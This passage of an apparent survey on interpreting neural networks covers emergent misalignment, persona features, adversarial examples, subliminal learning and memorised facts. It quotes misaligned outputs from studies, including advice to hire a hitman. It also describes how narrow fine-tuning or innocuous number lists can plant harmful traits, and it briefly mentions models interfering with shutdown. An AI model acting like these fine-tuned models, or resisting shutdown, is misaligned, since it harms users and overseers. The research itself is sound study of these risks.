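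The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of information when it becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but object to parts of the comparison. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and all or nothing, and they thought the first draft had not shown this in the model. Twenty-five active directions also seemed to them a lot compared with the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. And the brain sustains a thought with loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token.

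Anthropic ran further experiments partly in response. When the model was given an artificial blend of two country names, its early layers reflected the mixture, but from the middle layers onwards it settled on one country. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at a time. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this points to a limited capacity but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. Their objections matter more to claims about consciousness than to using the lens to read activations.

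The lens can find only concepts that match a single token, which is its main limitation for the question of vocabulary. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. The lens also doesn't show how its words are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a fact about spiders or from a story in which eight people run away from a spider. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to score whole phrases against an activation, which would help with the first problem, but the phrases still have to come from existing language.

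Gurnee and colleagues also report that they cannot interpret the highest-ranked words at some positions and layers. These words might be noise from the averaging, fragments of a concept that has no single-token name, or an accurate reading of something the researchers do not recognise.

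## Emergent misalignment: naming a newly found behaviour

In early 2025, researchers found a behaviour that had no name, and they named it before anyone knew its cause. They found it while fine-tuning language models, which means giving a finished model further training on a small set of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

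The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", it suggested looking for expired medicines that might make the user woozy, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman.

To measure this, the researchers sampled many answers to eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values and, separately, on coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for values counted as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with never for the original and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

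Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, so the flaws alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the behaviour depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. They also found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but lacked the broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

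### Opium's dormitive virtue

The term "emergent misalignment" identifies a kind of behaviour and the sort of training that came before it, but not how the training leads to the behaviour. Saying that a model recommends a hitman because it is emergently misaligned is therefore an empty explanation. A would-be doctor in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* gives the same kind of explanation when he says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to make people sleep.

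Comparing "emergent misalignment" to "dormitive virtue" is unfair if nobody offers the name as an explanation, and Betley and colleagues call the cause an important open question. Even "dormitive virtue" implies that the next dose of opium will work too, and that the sleep comes from the drug rather than the warm bed. Similarly, treating insecure code as one case of a general effect was a claim that could have been false. Other groups tested it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also got the effect by training on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. The effect was strongest when their questions were formatted like the training data.

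The word "emergent" is harder to defend. In the article's supplementary notes, the researchers say they use it for abilities that appear in larger models and would not be expected from smaller ones. They found hardly any of the effect in GPT-4o-mini, and cite two studies that found more in Qwen3-32B than in the smaller Qwen3-8B. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found slightly less in the larger Qwen model, and no clear relationship with size across eight open models. The name therefore includes a claim about size that needs its own evidence, as does the claim that a model gives sorryfusals only when it is unsure.

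### Persona features

OpenAI researchers looked for a cause inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, noted that people would describe the training task as writing insecure code and the result as being generally evil. They suspected that neither description matched what had changed in the model. They therefore trained a feature dictionary with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and ran the model on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. For each feature they computed

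rise = (average activity after fine-tuning) − (average activity before)

Wang and colleagues steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. Misaligned models behaved better when these features were turned down. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character.

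*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B, turning down a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut the rate from 17–28% to about 1%.

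These were the best results, and only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected by label caused any misalignment. Still, the selected features raised the misalignment rate to between 2% and 5% on average in three of the models. Features picked at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning raised it to 0.2% or less, so the labels helped the researchers find features that control the behaviour.

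Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that make such answers more likely, along with those characters' other habits. Unlike an appeal to a dormitive virtue, this explanation refers to something that existed before the fine-tuning and that researchers can measure separately. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when more of the examples were bad.

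If the explanation is right, stories about villains might cause misalignment too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features, and many of these were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Perhaps a model has to give the bad answers itself, as the assistant, before its character shifts. Vetter and colleagues also think the phrasing of machine-written text may matter.

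### Persona vectors and a shared direction

Persona vectors don't require a dictionary. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and take the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting the resulting direction changes the amount of emergent misalignment, both in a finished model and during fine-tuning. A persona vector starts from an existing word such as "evil", so it can show that a familiar trait is involved but cannot reveal an unfamiliar one.

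Soligo and colleagues instead extracted a direction from each misaligned model's own activations. The directions from models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. If this held generally, "emergent misalignment" could refer to a particular structure inside a model as well as a type of behaviour.

Li and colleagues found that it does not hold generally. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about −0.04. In the model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

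The format of the training data seems to be part of the reason. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming exercises, the old and new directions in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46. Switching from advice to code or from code to advice also reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

### Why models learn the general trait

A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could fit its training examples by giving bad advice only about money. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that general misalignment is much easier to reach in training than this narrow kind, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no run that fitted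 the financial advice at least as well as another but behaved noticeably better elsewhere. They searched with only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may exist that ordinary training seldom reaches.

Reinforcement learning gives further evidence that the general trait is easy to learn. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for inaccurate answers. The models received only a score for each answer, with no examples to copy, yet many became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

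Emergent misalignment cannot be caused only by fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, the rival explanation that the title of Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Wang and colleagues produced the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues produced it in a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. But the base model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside the code of a web application. This made it hard to tell misaligned answers from merely insecure code.

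### Whether judges agree

If emergent misalignment is a real category, people who know the definition should agree on which answers belong to it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with 320 answers from a related experiment, in which models saw harmful examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned. On the agreement scale used for "derail", human annotators scored 0.92 with each other and 0.87 with a model judge, so the definition is a good description.

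Agreement is lower on how bad an answer is. Li and colleagues compared a person's scores for 200 answers with a model's and found a correlation of 0.60. This disagreement matters because the usual method turns a score into a yes or no at an arbitrary threshold. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

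Comparisons within a study are safer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in more than 96% of 75 comparisons, moving the threshold anywhere between 20 and 40 did not change whether a later round of training raised or lowered the rate.

Groups also define the category differently. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misaligned, but not a mere wish for more power. A judge asked about "human values" might well mark that wish down. The standard test also detects misalignment in models trained on harmless data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Hao and Andrews, in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, found the same with several ordinary datasets. After reading the answers, they concluded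 that some, but not all, of those the test counted as misaligned don't fit the definition.

Some claims about the behaviour have also turned out to depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Most of this apparent recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment. The models and data differ, so the later result does not refute this, but it is a reason to check the length of the examples.

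### One phenomenon or several

Domingues and colleagues replaced the single rate with eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discrimination and hostility to humanity. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and tested them on 3,202 items. They left out any items from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour they measured

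shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, half of the largest possible increase.

The misalignment rate on the original eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. For a longer set of 56 questions, the correlation was 0.90. Different sets of questions therefore seem to measure something in common.

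Rates on the eight original questions are a much weaker guide to which behaviours have changed. In 68% of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Repeated sampling of the test items typically produced a largest difference of about 0.07. Even a rate of zero can be misleading. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics gave a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but raised deception by 0.31. Insecure code, the dataset that started the research, also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance variation in training.

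The effects of the persona features are just as varied. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did increase falsehoods. Vetter and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 2, one at a time, and asked it the same question each time. One feature produced a demand for worship, another rigid rules about gender, and the third a call for mass mobilisation.

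Emergent misalignment is therefore probably best understood as a family of effects with the same kind of cause. Researchers can use the concept to predict that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area may damage its behaviour in others, but not what form the damage will take.

The original model's activations allow a more specific prediction. For each of 822 new prompts, Li and colleagues measured how far the activation lay from the average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the two were almost unrelated. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported results from the layer that worked best, so predictions for a single prompt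 would be less accurate. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation.

### Whether "persona" misleads

Li and colleagues argue that this pattern counts against the persona explanation. If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, the model should behave like one told to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75. The correlation averaged −0.08 when they instead told the original models to be evil, and was +0.43 when they showed those models eight evil answers. They conclude that researchers should be wary of describing models in human terms.

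Olmo was an exception to the averages, because its correlation was almost the same when it was told to be evil (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The persona explanation also doesn't require the character to be always equally active. If prompts that resemble the training data bring it out more strongly, harmfulness will fall with distance from that data, as Li and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence against a complete and permanent change of character, but weaker evidence against persona features.

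Gupta and colleagues worry more generally that words such as "deception" encourage readers to infer intentions that no experiment has tested. They give the example of models that interfered with being shut down. Later work traced much of this behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. They ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that a behaviour occurs, has harmful effects, or has a particular cause. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) adds that human terms, though often useful, can keep researchers from considering other ways to build and study models.

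Defenders of human terms reply that these terms warn people about risks efficiently and help researchers decide what to look for. They also object that calling a trait such as goal-directedness "anthropomorphic" assumes that only humans can have it. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this and ask only that researchers define the terms in each study by something they can measure.

The toxic persona feature meets that demand fairly well, because it has an exact direction and a tested effect. Wang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on their label, since the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models they had rewarded for bad answers. But "persona" fits some of the other nine features poorly, since their labels include "understatement", "scathing review" and miscellaneous fiction.

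Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens directions that are active on villains' speech and sarcasm, and strengthening those directions makes other answers harmful. This main finding can be stated without the word "persona", which adds the claim that a character's traits occur together. Researchers can test that claim by strengthening one feature and checking which traits appear together. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature produced the illegal advice but not the falsehoods.

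## Behaviour driven by patterns people cannot perceive

The features behind emergent misalignment were active on text that people can read, such as villains' speech, but other behaviour depends on patterns that people cannot perceive. The best-known examples involve adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. For example, a network may label a picture a cat when it still looks like a dog to people.

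In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make these mistakes by responding to real patterns, which mean nothing to people but also help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Researchers had tended to treat the mistakes as quirks of the networks.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph x they chose a new class. They then searched the images very close to x for the one that the network most strongly assigned to that class:

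altered image = the x′ that minimises loss(x′, new class), with distance(x′, x) ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change too small to notice. They labelled each altered image with its new class, so the collection included images that looked like dogs but were labelled "cat". They then trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

In one version, the new classes were random. In the other, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog image might be relabelled "cat". A person who learned from the visible content of that second set would call every dog in the test a cat. The experiment used both versions on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

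| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new classes at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Gabriel Goh later showed that, with random labels, a network can get a small part of its accuracy from visible features, because the alterations slightly strengthen these too. This is less of a concern when an image's old class determines its new one, because the visible features then suggest the wrong class.

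Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, building images that kept only the features used by a network trained to withstand small alterations. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was much harder to fool.

### A definition that describes nothing visible

In this research, a feature is any rule f that assigns a number to an image, rather than a pattern in a network's activations. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if

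average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but the opponent can push its average below zero in the second. Suppose cats are labelled +1, and a feature for pointed ears averages 0.8 in the first test. If invisible changes can lower this by only 0.1, the feature is robust. A faint pattern of pixels might average 0.6, but if the same changes can lower it by 1.5, its average falls to −0.9 and it indicates the wrong class.

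Invisible changes can have such large effects because they add up. If a feature is the sum of 3,000 pixel values, some with a minus sign, then changing each value by one step of brightness in the right direction moves the sum by 3,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 55.

The definition is exact, and anyone with enough images can use it to check whether a given rule qualifies. The formulas can always replace the term. But the definition doesn't describe what any of these features looks like. With the retinal classifier, researchers could at least suggest visible properties, such as the angles between vessels. Here, the class is defined partly by people's inability to notice the allowed changes, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon".

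They acknowledge that the definition is slightly too broad, because it also includes a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Such a combination could not have produced their results.

### Bugs, whiskers and superposition

Some adversarial images don't involve useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them could not classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are in general. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations of images from them alone.

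*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people might be able to describe some of these features.

More recent work looks for the cause in superposition, which packs features so tightly that they overlap. In the earlier toy model, raising the contracts feature by 1 lowers the reading for dogs by 0.6. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attack can change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. The alteration looks like noise because those many features have nothing else in common.

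This account and the earlier one may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training a network to resist attacks makes it drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. But *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which also attributes the attacks' success to overlapping features, notes that researchers do not expect any single explanation to cover every case.

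### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered a similar effect in language models, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They give one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt, or standing instruction, to love cats. They then have it continue thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

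The size of the effect varies widely. For one Qwen model, Nief and colleagues found that the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best training setting. It reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing told the model it was ChatGPT. When the training and testing prompts didn't match, most of the effect disappeared, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. Students can also acquire misaligned behaviour this way.

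People see nothing about animals in the lists. Cloud and colleagues also had other language models examine the data, and the models could not identify the trait either.

### A theorem about one training step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect without mentioning what the data is about. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it for a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. If the teacher's weights change by Δ, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its own weights in the direction

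step ∝ Jᵀ(JΔ)

where Jᵀ turns a wanted change in the outputs back into a change in the weights. The overlap between this step and Δ is |JΔ|², which is a square and so cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and one small step towards loving cats changes the teacher's weights by (3, 1), the direction that increases its love of cats fastest. If an unrelated output changes by 1 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second, the step changes it by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. To copy this change, a student with the same starting weights moves them along 5 × (1, 2) = (5, 10). This also increases the student's love of cats, in proportion to 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25. In a student with different starting weights, the output and the trait would depend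 on the weights in different ways, so copying the output would not necessarily increase its love of cats.

The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training using a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and then the student learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, but it classified 55% of them correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

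On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only less than 0.01, but when the researchers removed this component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student copied the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem also causes the effect over many steps, at least in this network. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the mathematics to explain why more extra outputs help and why noise can work better than real images. Noise exercises more of the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share.

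### How important is a shared starting model?

The theorem does not rule out transfer between models that start with different weights, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained many students under different settings and compared them with controls trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control.

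| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

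A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect requires LoRA, a light form of training. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA because it appeared when they used LoRA but disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of a small Pythia model and still produced the effect.

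### From numbers to a direction

An early explanation of the effect in language models was token entanglement, in which making one number more likely also makes a particular animal more likely. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between two tokens can mean several things, for example that their probabilities rise and fall together in the model's outputs or that the numbers the model stores for each are similar. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without entangled tokens. They traced most of it to rare "divergence tokens", the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

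This shows where the signal is but not how it makes the student love cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the numbers. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the student's preference for cats almost disappeared. Adding the student's learned direction to a model that had not been trained on the lists made that model prefer cats too.

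The explanation also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well the teacher's direction worked for steering correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. Steering did not work at all for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the expected direction in students of steered teachers but not in students of instructed teachers. The conflict may come partly from how each group computed its directions. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, while Hadley and Gultepe compared requests for information about different animals. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a single direction on the instructed teacher's lists, which is harder to reconcile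 with the theory.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe call this kind of connection semantic, and contrast it with accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student to find out which kind matters. Noise should weaken semantic connections but create more accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, which suggests that accidental connections play a large part.

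Arbitrary connections may not fully explain subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours, among other traits, and found that a student model often moves towards the teacher's trait and also towards similar ones. We would have no reason to expect this if the connections were completely arbitrary.

In some models, researchers can write down much of the pattern. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its reply with each number. They built new lists by drawing each number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect.

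Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal without using a teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers, calculated how learning each one would affect the model's answer, and left selected numbers out of the training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained from different random starts, so a list of the numbers that push one model towards elephants does not show which numbers would do the same for another. Long and Paulo write that they are unsure why the method works.

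If the connections between those numbers and elephants are accidental, English isn't missing a word for them, because there is nothing to describe except how this model's weights happen to respond to the numbers.

### Reading "cats" from a list of numbers

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) nevertheless recovered plain English from the lists. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, in place of the system prompt, so that the model predicted the lists better. They then asked the model to state its system prompt, much as other researchers had asked Gemma to explain its new words. They built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best helped the model predict the numbers.

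Eighteen of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". On average, the recovered prompts closed about 75% of the gap in prediction error between the model's default prompt and the teacher's actual instruction. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts based on examples from the lists and the scores of earlier attempts, it never named the animal.

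The method also worked on lists from which Llama students had learned almost no preference. Hu and colleagues could get those students to acquire the preference by changing the training, so the lists did contain the information. Researchers can also identify an acquired trait from the student, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) does by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions for words.

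"Written by a model that loves cats" is therefore a true description of a list, but it explains where the list came from without describing the pattern in it. The right model can use the description to predict the numbers, but a person cannot. Reading it also would not enable her to sort new lists by the teacher's favourite animal, which was the test of a description for "derail".

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the relabelled photographs, and all of them learned something about ordinary ones. The designs that learned most were also the ones that the original network's adversarial images fooled most often. At least some of the patterns behind adversarial images must therefore be in the photographs rather than in one network's weights, so pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs in a way that nobody has put into words a viewer could use. A short phrase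 might be enough if the difference is a trace of whiskers, but if it is a mixture of thousands of faint, unrelated features, even a complete description might be too long for a viewer to apply.

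## Memorised facts: behaviour with no description shorter than a list

The relabelled photographs of Ilyas and colleagues still contained patterns that a network could learn and apply to new photographs. Networks can also learn labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every photograph in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. One network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.8% on new ones, no better than guessing. Trained on the correct labels, it reached 100% and 85.8%. Another network learned about a million random labels on ImageNet with 95.2% accuracy.

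Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights are enough. In their construction, d weights place the photographs along a line. Each photograph then gets one threshold and one weight, which adjust the output from that point on to match the photograph's label. The network is in effect a list of labels, with two numbers for each photograph.

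*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on randomly labelled photographs can still learn properties of the photographs themselves, which sometimes helps and sometimes harms later training. We might be able to describe those properties, but we could not use the description to work out which random label a photograph has.

### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

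Language models also memorise facts that follow few rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model recalled correctly.

The researchers divided the process into three stages. The first two layers combine the tokens of the athlete's name. The next five turn the name into an activation that encodes the sport. Later layers, especially one component of layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. When the researchers replaced this last stage with a linear readout, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. When they also simplified the earlier stages, it fell to about 85%.

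For names of two tokens, the first stage does little more than add a list of numbers for the first name to a list for the surname. This makes the middle stage necessary, because

(Michael Jordan) + (Tim Duncan) = (Michael Duncan) + (Tim Jordan)

If a direction gave both of these basketball players a reading of 1, the readings for the two invented names would also add up to 2, so at least one of them would look like a basketball player. The middle layers must therefore respond to combinations of names. A single neuron can do this by computing

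ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

where each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith.

The Google DeepMind team first tested whether many neurons work independently, each recognising certain athletes and supplying all the model's stored facts about them. But cutting the connections between the five layers made the predictions worse, so later layers build on earlier ones. Different facts about Michael Jordan also depended on mostly different neurons.

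Their other hypothesis was that the first few of these layers scramble each name into an activation unlike any other name's, and the rest look up the sport. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the scrambled activations. But the readings improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version, in which the early layers also do some of the lookup, fitted the results but was extremely hard to test.

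The researchers did find a "baseball neuron", which separated baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.89. Removing it worsened the model's predictions for baseball players. But in other text the neuron was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". It was also only one of about 50,000 neurons in the five layers.

### Whether there was anything to find

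The Google DeepMind team then considered whether the middle stage had any meaningful steps to discover. They call a task pure memorisation if knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others, except by showing how common each answer is. In such a task, a feature like "first name is George" covers many athletes but says almost nothing about their sport. "Is LeBron James" settles the sport, but only for one person. Anyone can write a neuron's response as a sum of features of this narrow kind, such as

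3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

When a task has general rules, a sum like this may have a shorter description. For example, a neuron that is active on thousands of photographs might be detecting a vertical edge. In pure memorisation, no general property of the inputs determines the answer, so the intermediate results need not correspond to anything simpler than these sums. If they don't, the only complete interpretation is the lookup table itself.

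This argument is persuasive for pure memorisation, but recalling athletes' sports is only close to pure memorisation, because the last token of a name is enough to guess the sport better than chance. The network might also organise its table in some regular way, for instance by adding up many weak guesses. The researchers acknowledged this possibility but did not know how to search efficiently for such patterns. Their failure to find any is weaker evidence than the argument, since they studied one model and tested two main hypotheses.

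### Neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later did find a meaningful intermediate step in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. When they made the neuron for Barack Obama strongly negative, the model's measured recall of facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while its recall for Donald Trump stayed at almost 1. Suppressing neurons this way had a similarly specific effect for 131 of 200 well-known people and places.

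They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated a single neuron for the person or thing named. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated a neuron for someone or something else. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

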